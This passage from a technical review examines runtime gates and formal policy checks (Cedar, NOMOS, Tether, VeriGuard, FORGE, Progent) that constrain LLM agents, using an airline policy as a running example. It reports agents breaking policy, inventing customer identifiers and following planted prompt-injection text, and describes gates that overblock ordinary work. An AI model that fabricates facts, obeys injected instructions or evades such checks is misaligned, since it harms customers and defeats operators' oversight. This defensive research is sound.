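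A company can also derive the tool list from its rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway from Amazon's cloud business that intercepts an agent's tool requests and checks each one against a set of policies. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (May 2026), the gateway also omits tools that the current policies would always deny from the list it gives the agent. This wouldn't help with R1, because the airline permits booking changes on other fares, so the tool has to stay on the list.

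### Conflicting, redundant and impossible rules

AgentCore's policies are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for deciding who may do what. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids some kind of request under stated conditions. Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. The order of the policies never affects the decision, so a Cedar rule set passes Ross's card test. Because Cedar also has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, an analyser can translate each policy into a logical formula and work out whether any request could satisfy it.

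AWS gives examples of the mistakes this can find:

- A policy permits a refund only if the customer's tier is both gold and platinum. No customer has two tiers, so the policy can never permit anything. The author meant "or".
- A policy permits a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100. It permits every discount.
- One policy permits gold customers' refunds below $100, while another forbids gold and platinum customers' refunds below $500. The second overrides the first.

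The first policy of the last pair has no effect, though its author presumably wanted gold customers to get their small refunds. The pair isn't strictly a contradiction, because Cedar still returns a decision for every request.

The analyser also checks for redundant policies, which an administrator could remove without changing any decision. These are harmless until someone tightens one of two overlapping permissions and the other still allows the same requests. If the analyser finds errors of these kinds, AgentCore does not attach the policies to the gateway.

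Another check compares two versions of a rule set. One version is more permissive than another if it allows every request the other allows and at least one more. In AWS's example, a shop excludes limited-edition products from bulk discounts, then narrows the exclusion to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old version would have refused, so the analyser reports the new version as more permissive, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. People edit rules far more often than they write them from scratch, so an airline may use this check most.

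All these checks consider one request at a time. That is enough for R1, which depends only on the fare of the booking. R4 depends on earlier refunds, so something outside Cedar has to add them up and supply the day's total with each request. The analyser could then confirm that no permitted refund takes the supplied total above $500, but not that the total is right. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier tool calls, as reported in InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). Rules that depend on earlier calls are harder to check in advance, and Ray's results show that the difficulty depends on what the rules can count.

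Administrators can also describe their rules in English and have a language model translate them into Cedar. AWS's software checks that the translation refers only to real tools and arguments, runs the analyser, and returns any errors to the model. AWS reports that this makes the translations significantly more accurate, but gives no figures. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses a verifier to guide an agent that writes Cedar policies, and *RAISE* (2026) uses symbolic evaluation to train models to do the same.

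Mondl and colleagues built a loop of this kind and tested it on a synthetic hospital policy of 88 rules. Hong and colleagues had turned only 23 of those rules into code by hand. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the Cedar policies, Cedar's tools checked them for impossible and conflicting rules, and a second model judged whether their meaning was right. Mondl and colleagues then replayed 300 recorded runs on ordinary tasks, in which the agent had been free to send raw requests. The policies blocked 91 of the runs, including all 89 in which the agent tried to write to a medical record.

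Mondl and colleagues take the high blocking rate as evidence that their policies cover more of the 88 rules than the hand-written code does. That may be true, but a single rule against all writing would have blocked the same 89 runs, and they didn't measure how much useful work an agent could still do. Across all their tests, the two rules triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient and to get confirmation before writing. Cedar's analyser should not flag either rule, since an agent could in principle satisfy both.

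### Rules that block their own precondition

Suppose a language model translates R2 as "block every tool until the agent has identified the customer". The agent needs the look-up tool to identify a customer, but the rule blocks that tool too, so the agent can never use any tool. A check that considers one request at a time could miss this, because a request from an agent that had already identified its customer would satisfy the rule, even though no sequence of calls leads to such a request.

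Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found this mistake when they used a language model to extract rules from τ²-bench's retail policy. NOMOS, which they described in October 2026, is a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for a gate. Each rule has five parts:

r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

The clause is the sentence in the written policy that the rule comes from, and the tools are those whose calls the rule can block. The predicate is a condition the gate can evaluate, such as whether a booking is basic economy. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed. The type is either FORBIDDEN, which blocks a call while the predicate is true, or PRECONDITION, which blocks it until the predicate is true. When a fact is missing, a PRECONDITION rule blocks the call and a FORBIDDEN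 rule lets it through.

Predicates come from a fixed vocabulary, with 34 of them for the three settings of τ²-bench. A person prepares this vocabulary and two tables to go with it. The Enable table lists the tools that can lift a block based on each predicate, and the Reads table lists the arguments that each predicate inspects. The compiler then makes four passes:

1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses.
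2. EXTRACT uses a language model to propose rules for each clause. The model may only fill in "block when" followed by a condition from the vocabulary, because an earlier version that let it write freely sometimes blocked the permitted case. This pass runs five times.
3. RESOLVE checks each proposed rule, or candidate, against the tool definitions and the two tables. It doesn't use a language model. A candidate then needs a majority of the five runs to survive.
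4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, with a record of every repair and rejection.

For R2, suppose EXTRACT proposes "block when the customer is not identified" for all the airline's tools. RESOLVE first confirms that the condition is in the vocabulary. It then searches the Enable table for tools that can identify a customer and finds the customer look-up. If the airline had no such tool, nothing could ever lift the block, and RESOLVE would reject the candidate. Next, it would drop any tool that lacks the arguments the predicate inspects, but this predicate inspects none, so all the tools stay. Finally, it removes the customer look-up from the set of blocked tools, T, by replacing T with T \ Enable[π], where Enable[π] is the set of tools in the Enable table for the predicate π.

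The repaired rule blocks everything except the customer look-up until the agent has identified the customer. This is still stricter than R2, which covers only account changes, but it allows conversations to begin. For rules about confirmation, such as R3, RESOLVE also exempts any tool that only reads information. Otherwise, the agent would need the customer's approval to check the status of a flight.

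Yu and colleagues counted the defects in the candidates for τ²-bench's airline and retail policies:

| Defect | Airline | Retail | What RESOLVE does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Removes that tool from the rule |
| The rule requires confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 | Limits the rule to tools that change something |
| The predicate inspects an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 | Removes that tool from the rule |
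| No tool in the setting can satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 | Rejects the rule |
| The rule covers every tool and has no narrower scope | 11 | 2 | Rejects the rule |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 | |

These are 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones. The candidates come from five readings of the same policy, so one mistake can count several times. After merging duplicates and dropping candidates without a majority, NOMOS kept ten airline rules and five retail rules.

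To find out what the checks prevented, Yu and colleagues turned them all off and compiled a separate set of candidates. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for airline and 3 of the 5 for retail could never work. With the checks on, the same candidates produced no rules that could never work.

A stronger model didn't remove the need for checking. EXTRACT normally used Gemma 4 26B, which is small enough for a company to run on its own computers. When Yu and colleagues tried a frontier model instead, 6 of its 91 candidate rules referred to an argument that their tool didn't have. The model also produced an authentication rule for the airline setting, which has no authentication tool, so the rule would have blocked all 14 of the airline's tools.

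RESOLVE checks for most defects one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass and still deadlock together. Suppose one rule blocks the customer look-up until the agent has looked up a booking, and another blocks the booking look-up until the agent has looked up the customer. Neither rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it, but together they block both calls. Yu and colleagues built a pair like this from their own vocabulary, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem.

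For rules as simple as these, a checker could list the tools that no rule blocks, add any tools that those would unblock, and repeat until the list stops growing. The agent could never use a tool that isn't on the final list. The check gets harder if a permission can lapse, as in NOMOS, where each change uses up the customer's confirmation.

### A rule that works and is still wrong

τ²-bench's telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. While Yu and colleagues were developing NOMOS, it turned this into a rule that blocks payment requests when a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule names a real tool and a condition that the gate can evaluate, so it passes every check in RESOLVE.

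Yu and colleagues exposed the mistake by replaying the rule over recorded conversations in which an agent had completed its task without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests. It also applied to the tool for resuming a suspended phone line, but would have blocked none of the 44 calls to that tool. The right repair is therefore to remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on the other.

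This test also happens before the gate goes into service, but it needs past conversations, and a company launching its first agent has none. A high rate of blocking doesn't always mean that a rule is wrong. Most of the blocks in the airline and retail replays came from agents that made a second change after a single "yes", which NOMOS counts as a violation. The airline's confirmation rule would have blocked 5 of the 6 bookings in successful conversations. NOMOS didn't flag it because it only flags rules that would block at least 90% of a tool's calls, though six calls are too few to show much.

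### NOMOS in live conversations

Yu and colleagues also tested the gate in live conversations, with Gemma 4 26B playing both the agent and the customer. To avoid scoring the gate against its own rules, they measured violations with separate handwritten rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer. The table gives violations as a share of the calls that change something, such as a booking or an order.

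| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that change something | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Share if one "yes" can cover several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| pass^4 | 21.2% | 34.4% | 24.6% | 22.8% |

The airline agent broke fewer rules partly because it made only a third as many changes with the gate as without it. The gate refused 226 attempted changes. But the agent also completed more tasks, and the gain in pass^4 is statistically significant. A forbidden change usually fails the task anyway, because it leaves the database in the wrong state. In retail, the agent made almost as many changes with the gate as without it, so making fewer changes explains little of the improvement there. The small drop in retail task success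 isn't statistically significant. Of the 40 retail violations that remained, 21 involved two rules that the compiler had never extracted from the policy.

The same ten airline rules also reduced violations by a different agent, Llama 3.3 70B, from 86.9% of its changes to 7.1%, although with the gate it made only 28 changes in 250 conversations.

NOMOS uses its language model before the agent runs, so each gate decision takes microseconds. Yu and colleagues compared this gate with one that has a language model read the conversation before each change. The second gate made 347 model calls over 250 conversations, and the conversations took 74% longer on average. Task success didn't differ significantly between the two gates.

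They also tested the gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in text that the agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policy, so they wrote one for each of its four settings. In the banking setting, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the gate and never with it. In 8 of 288 cases, though, the agent followed an attacker's instructions to pay someone already in the account's history, which the policy allowed.

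The workplace chat setting, based on Slack, shows that repairing a rule can make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. One rule blocked messages to unknown recipients by inspecting an argument called "recipient". Several of the chat tools have no such argument, so the rule never fired for them, and 15 of 105 attacks got through. An additional check before the run found the mismatch and substituted a broader predicate. No attacks got through after that, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The broader predicate blocks any target that the user hasn't named, and ordinary tasks in this setting often involve a channel or link that the agent finds by reading.

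### Proofs about code and sequences of calls

NOMOS checks for a fixed list of defects. A company that wants a guarantee about what its rules achieve together needs a proof, such as the Lean proofs that a language model wrote for *Tether*'s policy.

*Tether*, from November 2026, monitors coding agents. It runs each shell command in a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command does, and translates this into abstract actions such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits all of these actions, *Tether* applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

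The policy keeps track of earlier actions through labels on files. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a sensitive list of servers over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. *Tether* allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the list changed the report's label from Public to Sensitive.

One of its proofs shows that information labelled Secret never reaches the agent. The labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Let T be the highest label on anything the agent has read so far. The policy permits the agent to read a file only if the file's label is no higher than Sensitive, so reading a file can't raise T above Sensitive. The same holds for receiving data from the network, and no other action changes T. So if T starts no higher than Sensitive, it never rises above Sensitive. When no such proof exists,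 the language model looks for a sequence of permitted actions that ends in the forbidden state. Such a sequence shows the policy's author where the policy is too weak.

*Tether* also proves general results about combining policies. Adding a permissive rule can't override an existing denial, and the order of the rules makes no difference, which is the property Ross's card test checks for. If one policy declares another as a requirement, nothing in the first can permit what the second denies. An airline's privacy team could therefore maintain R5 without reading every rule that customer service adds.

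None of these proofs covers the translation from a command to abstract actions. A program can copy a file in many ways, and if *Tether* fails to recognise one of them, the labels will be wrong and the policy may permit an upload it should block. The developers tested for such gaps by generating random sequences of file operations and comparing the results with the correct ones. The risk is smaller for the airline, because each of its tool calls already names the action and its arguments.

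In tests on recorded runs, *Tether* blocked all 344 attacks that involved only actions it can model. It also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Its developers had used benchmark runs to refine the policy, so the rate of false alarms could be higher on new tasks. Some attacks are outside its scope, such as putting malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply proof to the code of the gate. A language model writes the policy as a Python program p, along with conditions that should hold before and after it runs. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove the statement

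{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if C_pre holds before p runs, C_post holds when it finishes. For R4, C_pre might be that the day's total and the proposed refund are not negative, and C_post that p answers "allow" only if their sum is at most $500. If the proof fails, the model uses the verifier's error message to revise the program.

The proof assumes that the program receives the right arguments, but during the run a language model fills them in from the agent's text. If the model reads a refund of $1,000 as $100, the program will correctly allow $100, but the customer will get $1,000. An example in VeriGuard's prompts shows how this could undermine R5. The text gives one recipient's email address and only the name of another, but the example output contains an address for each, so a gate for R5 would be approving an address that the model had guessed.

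VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to zero on Agent Security Bench, which tests agents against four kinds of attack. A simpler method, in which a language model judged each action directly, also reduced it to zero, but agents completed fewer tasks (40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard). When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's steps one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof. The benchmark therefore can't measure how much the proof contributes, although an airline might still want the proof for cases that no benchmark includes.

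### From the sentence to the formal rule

A proof about a formal rule can't show that the rule means the same as the English sentence it came from, because the sentence has no formal meaning to compare the rule with. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) lists among its assumptions that the policy faithfully represents what the user intended.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* identifies this step as the field's bottleneck. The survey reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. Such translations are usually grammatical, so a syntax check doesn't catch the errors. Newer models may do better, and the rate for rules like R1 could be quite different because PDDL describes actions, starting points and goals rather than permissions.

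NOMOS made a mistake of this kind with the original of R1. It compiled the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the tool for updating flights whenever the booking is basic economy. The agent needs the same tool to change a cabin, so the rule also blocks the cabin changes that the policy allows.

This rule passed RESOLVE, and the replay didn't flag it. The hand-written rule that Yu and colleagues used to count violations had the same fault, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it either. They found the fault by having a stronger language model review a sample of refused calls and then checking the disagreements against the transcripts. That model was not very reliable. In another audit, 30 of its 77 disagreements with the hand-written rules were its own mistakes about facts in the transcript.

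Translations can also leave out parts of a policy. NOMOS proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Checking the finished rules alone can't show that one is missing. But each NOMOS rule includes the policy sentence it came from, so a person could list the sentences that have no rule and decide whether they need one.

VeriGuard tries to catch misunderstandings earlier by asking the user about anything ambiguous in the request. If no user is available, it proceeds with the most plausible interpretation. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only if the user checks that the generated conditions match what they meant. That check is hard for someone who wrote the policy in English because they don't read formal logic.

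Sometimes the original sentence is ambiguous. R3 requires explicit confirmation of each change, and the τ²-bench policies similarly require the agent to list the details of an action and get a "yes" before updating the database. If the agent lists three changes and the customer says "yes" once, NOMOS counts only the first change as confirmed. Letting one "yes" cover all three would cut the ungated airline agent's violation rate by almost half. The airline has to choose between these readings before anyone can translate R3 correctly.

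## Enforcing rules at each tool call

Even if the airline settles what R3 means, translates all seven rules correctly and proves that they never conflict, it still can't tell whether the agent's next booking change is allowed. R1 depends on the booking's fare class, which is in the database before the customer calls, but nobody knows yet which booking the agent will try to change. R3 depends on what the customer says and R4 on the day's earlier refunds, and neither exists when an engineer checks the rules in advance. Something has to collect these facts and apply the rules each time the agent proposes a call.

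### One booking change, step by step

A customer writes, "Please move my flight to Tuesday," and gives a name, a postcode and a booking number. The agent looks up the customer and the booking, finds a Tuesday flight with a free seat, and proposes a call to the tool that changes bookings. The call names the booking and the new flight. It goes to the gate before it reaches the tool, and the gate picks out the rules that cover this tool:

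| Rule | What must be true | Where the gate finds the fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The booking is not basic economy | The fare in the booking record | Pass |
| R2 | The agent has identified the customer | The result of the customer look-up | Pass |
| R3 | The customer has confirmed this change | The customer's messages | Block |

The customer asked for a Tuesday flight but hasn't agreed to this one, which may leave at six in the morning and cost $80 more. The gate blocks the call and, instead of a tool result, the agent receives a message such as "Blocked by R3. The customer must confirm the new flight and price. The booking has not changed." The agent gives the customer the details. After the customer says "yes", the agent proposes the same call again and the gate allows it.

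If the booking had been basic economy, the gate would have refused the call and returned R1 as the reason, and asking the customer more questions would not have helped. The agent could only have explained the refusal or transferred the customer to a staff member.

The gate also has to update its facts after each call. In NOMOS, an attempted change uses up the customer's confirmation even if the tool fails. Yu and colleagues describe a case where a customer confirmed a booking, the tool rejected the agent's call because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking. The gate blocked the second attempt, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the block because an agent that retries by itself can drift from what the customer approved. It seems harsh on a customer who had already said yes. A gate could allow a retry if the flight, passengers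 and price were unchanged, but someone would have to write that check.

### Whose word counts as a fact

The gate must not treat the agent's own statements as facts. It exists because the model may be mistaken or manipulated, and a gate that accepted "the customer has agreed" from the agent would fail in exactly those cases. Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's banking tasks with planted text which claimed that the account holder had already approved the attacker's payment. Without a gate, the attack succeeded in 50 of 144 cases. With the gate it never did, because a claim in a document doesn't count as a fact. (In seven cases the agent did send a payment that the attack had prompted to someone already in the account's history.)

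A customer's statements are good evidence of what the customer wants, but not of when they booked. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, describe a τ²-bench task in which the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with a gate that checked the booking database passed all 16 attempts, while agents without one passed at most 1 of 16.

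Tool results can also depend on something the agent made up. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a retail conversation in which the customer was reluctant to share identifying details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task with full marks. A gate for R2 that only recorded whether a look-up had succeeded would count this customer as identified. The paper proposes gates that reject any identifier they can't trace to an earlier step in the session. For R2, the name and postcode would have to appear in the customer's own messages.

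Even a genuine database record may result from something an attacker did earlier. The NOMOS banking rule allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, and Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could get into that history by sending the user an unsolicited payment. AgentDojo's attacks can't create transactions, so the paper's results don't show how well the gate would block this attack.

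### When a fact is missing

Suppose the agent proposes to change a booking it never looked up. A gate that relies on earlier tool results has no fare class to check. If R1 is written as "block when the booking is basic economy", the gate allows the call because nothing shows that the booking is basic economy. If R1 is written as "block until the record shows another fare class", the gate blocks the call, and the agent can fix this by looking up the booking.

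These two versions of R1 differ only when the fare is missing. One may then cause an unnecessary look-up, which takes a second or so, while the other may allow a forbidden change, which may be hard to reverse. The NOMOS compiler therefore favours blocking until a fact is shown when a clause concerns confirmation or authorisation. However, its own basic economy rule uses the riskier version, which allows the change when the fare is missing. Blocking until a fact is shown can leave the agent stuck if no tool can supply the fact, and this is one of the defects NOMOS checks for before the run.

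Another solution is for the gate to read the fare from the database itself, as the gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* do. But Reddy and colleagues let a call through if the gate's own code fails, so that bugs in the gate don't block legitimate work. With that setting, a database fault could switch R1 off without anyone noticing. An airline might accept this for seat changes but prefer to block refunds when the gate fails.

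### Four gates written by hand

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates for τ²-bench's airline domain, none of which calls a language model. The gates cover cancellations, baggage charges, the number of passengers, and a requirement to read a record before changing it.

In 78% of the GPT-4o mini agent's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. Nothing marks these conversations as failures, so an operator can't tell which ones to retry.

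With the gates, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 conversations. A repeat with three times as many conversations gave almost the same gain (30.8% to 43.1%). The chance of passing a task five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Success on the other 24 tasks rose by five percentage points, which could easily be chance.

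Reddy and colleagues then checked each blocked call against the benchmark's reference solution and counted a block as correct if the reference solution also avoids that call. They also included a fifth gate, for the basic economy rule.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be allowed | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage charges | 42 | 2 |
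| No changes to basic economy | 18 | 15 |
| Number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, which shows that hand-written rules can be wrong. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered task success. The basic economy gate, the closest to R1, wrongly blocked three calls.

The same four gates also raised the success rate of GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is less certain, since nobody has repeated it and the confidence interval for the increase nearly reaches zero. But the gates blocked a call in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 conversations, so the stronger model still proposes forbidden changes.

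The gains are likely to be smaller elsewhere, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates for the same policy and tasks they tested them on, and because the benefit depends on tools that carry out forbidden calls. The tools in τ²-bench's retail setting already reject many of these calls. On eight retail tasks, success was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with a set of them, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Much of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. If the airline can put a rule inside the tool, it doesn't need a separate gate for it.

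### Rules about what an action depends on

A gate for R5 must check more than the address on a message. The same email may be harmless if the agent wrote it from a public timetable but forbidden if the agent used a passenger's file. To track this, FORGE, the runtime monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, records a run's messages, tool calls and tool results as a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced.

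FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. One rule is:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

FORGE denies an action if it sends something outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Further rules pass the untrusted and sensitive labels from each event to the events that depend on it. For example, an event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains planted instructions, opens a confidential file, then tries to email an outside address. The email receives both labels, so FORGE blocks it. In five trials of a similar attack on GPT-4.1 mini, a prompt telling the agent not to leak data failed every time, while FORGE's policies stopped every attempt. The agent still completed all the harmless versions of the task.

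Datalog evaluation always finishes and gives one answer, so the gate always reaches a definite decision. The median decision took less than a millisecond on the τ²-bench airline tasks.

It is hard to tell what influenced a language model's message, so FORGE assumes that the message depends on everything in the model's context. This is safe, but once the agent has opened a confidential file, everything it writes with that file in its context counts as depending on the file. A strict policy built on these labels can therefore block a lot of ordinary work. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues started from a GPT-4o agent with a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time, and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. Under the strict policy, attack success fell to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks.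 Under a more detailed policy, which checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks.

FORGE's results on τ²-bench are more encouraging, though the best-known figure probably overstates the benefit. Yu and colleagues report that an earlier version raised successful trials from 52 of 90 to 88 of 90, but on only six selected tasks. Task selection can greatly affect the result. Reddy and colleagues gained 30 percentage points on eight tasks chosen for their policy violations, compared with 12.4 on all 50. The current version of Palumbo and colleagues' paper covers all the airline and retail tasks and three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points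 on the airline tasks, while Gemini lost 1.5.

### Rules that do more than block

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. The check is sensibly worded because it also covers recipients that the software doesn't recognise. Other enforcements stop the agent, have the language model reconsider, or carry out a predefined action.

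A rule that takes a fixed action could help with R6, which a gate that only blocks calls can't enforce. For example, an AgentSpec rule could send any missing receipt when the agent finishes its task, though a crash might keep the rule from running.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control household robots and drive cars. The rules caught over 90% of unsafe code. Without rules, the household agent carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, such as pouring water over a laptop, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. These results show that AgentSpec can express the necessary rules. They are weaker evidence of how well the rules would handle new dangers, because Wang and colleagues wrote them from descriptions of the risks in the tests. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules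 instead, they caught 87% of risky code and prevented the violation in five of eight driving scenarios.

### Permissions from the request or from the policy

The rules described so far come from an organisation or a developer and stay the same for every user. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) derives most of an agent's permissions from the user's request. A language model reads the request and lists the tool calls the task should need, including their permitted arguments, and a gate blocks all other calls.

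In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list turns out to include summarising recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, so the language model proposes a new set of permissions. A solver then compares the two sets. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

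A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing that P didn't. Here P′ adds new tools, so it needs approval. Suppose one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if this fools the language model into proposing permission to send email, the solver will detect the expansion, and whoever approves expansions can refuse it. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval.

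Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. But Shi and colleagues ran that test with every expansion of permissions approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore couldn't have stopped any attack, and the low rate came from the permissions the language model chose. When a person reviewed the permissions, no attacks succeeded.

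Yu and colleagues reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with NOMOS, whose rules came from a written banking policy. Gemma 4 26B was the agent throughout and also wrote Progent's permissions. They ran each combination of 16 tasks and nine attack goals twice.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
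| Progent, automatic | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent involved two requests. One was to pay a bill "like last month", and the other was to pay the bill in a particular file. Neither request names the account to be paid, so permissions derived from the request can't restrict the recipient, and a payment to the attacker's account is allowed. The NOMOS rule allows payments only to recipients that the user named or that already appear in the transaction history, however the user phrases the request. It stopped every payment to the attacker, but it also blocked the genuine payment for the second request, because the biller's account number appeared only in the file.

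The rerun is more useful for understanding why Progent failed than for measuring the gap between the two systems. Yu and colleagues developed NOMOS and wrote the banking policy, which they revised once after seeing it interfere with ordinary tasks. Progent's own tests used GPT-4o, which may write better permissions than Gemma. With only 16 tasks, the difference in ordinary task success between Progent and NOMOS isn't statistically significant.

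Relying on the request creates a more basic problem for the airline. Progent assumes that the user is benign, which is reasonable for a personal assistant, but the airline has R1 partly because customers ask for changes that their tickets don't allow. If a customer asks to move a basic economy flight, permissions derived from the request would include the call that R1 forbids.

The two sources work better together. Progent also accepts fixed policies from an organisation, and permissions derived from a request can't override what those policies forbid. The airline could set R1 to R5 as fixed policies, then use each request to narrow the agent's permissions further. For example, an agent answering a question about baggage doesn't need permission to issue refunds. The rerun didn't test this combination.

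### What gates cost in usefulness

On AgentDojo's four settings, the cost of the NOMOS gates varied enormously. Without any attack, the agent's success on ordinary tasks changed as follows:

| Setting | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Email and calendar | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Yu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to whether the user names the target of each action. A bank customer usually says whom to pay or has paid them before, while the Slack agent often finds its target by reading messages, which is also how an attacker's link reaches it. The airline's booking rules should therefore interfere little with legitimate requests, since customers ask about their own bookings. R5 could interfere more if the agent often has to write to hotels or insurers whose addresses it finds in documents.

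### The "verifier tax"

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left under 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The survey calls this the verifier tax. The evidence comes from a single study and has the survey's lowest certainty rating.

The full results of that study, by Sah and colleagues, don't show that blocking made safe agents fail. They tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the original τ-bench. In one setup, the agent called its tools directly. In another, the same model planned each step, proposed a call and then checked its own proposal with policy rules added to its prompt. After a rejection, it received the reason and could try again. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the last proposal anyway.

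The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in retail. The under-5% figure covers 11 of the 12 combinations of model, setting and setup, but four of those 11 had no verifier. Without a verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed 0% of tasks safely in both settings, so adding one could not lower that rate.

Overall success hardly changed either. Conversations with a planner and verifier succeeded 18.7% of the time when the verifier rejected something but no tool returned an error, compared with 21.3% when neither happened. The clear drawback was extra computation. These setups used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, though some of the extra tokens went to planning rather than verification.

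The safe success rate was so low largely because the agents invented identifiers, as in the "John Doe" conversation. Sah and colleagues attribute over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail to this. A language model that reads a proposed call can't easily tell whether a customer number came from a tool or was invented. The verifier also sometimes confused the look-ups that identify a customer with calls that change data. It is still unclear how a verifier could intercept 94% of unsafe proposals when nearly all the successful retail conversations still contained a violation. The rule about three rejections doesn't explain this, since it took effect in only 28 conversations. Perhaps the verifier and the script that counted violations checked for different things.

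Other studies found that gates raised task success, as the table shows. A safe success is a completed task with no violation of the rules the study checked.

| Study and agent | Setting | Success, no gate → gate | Safe success, no gate → gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Sah and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
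| Reddy and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | Airline | 29.6% → 42.0% | Not measured |
| Palumbo and colleagues, three models | Airline | 74.7% → 81.5% | Not measured |
| Yu and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B | Airline | 39.2% → 47.6% | 32.4% → 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B | Retail | 52.4% → 50.2% | 41.0% → 47.8% |

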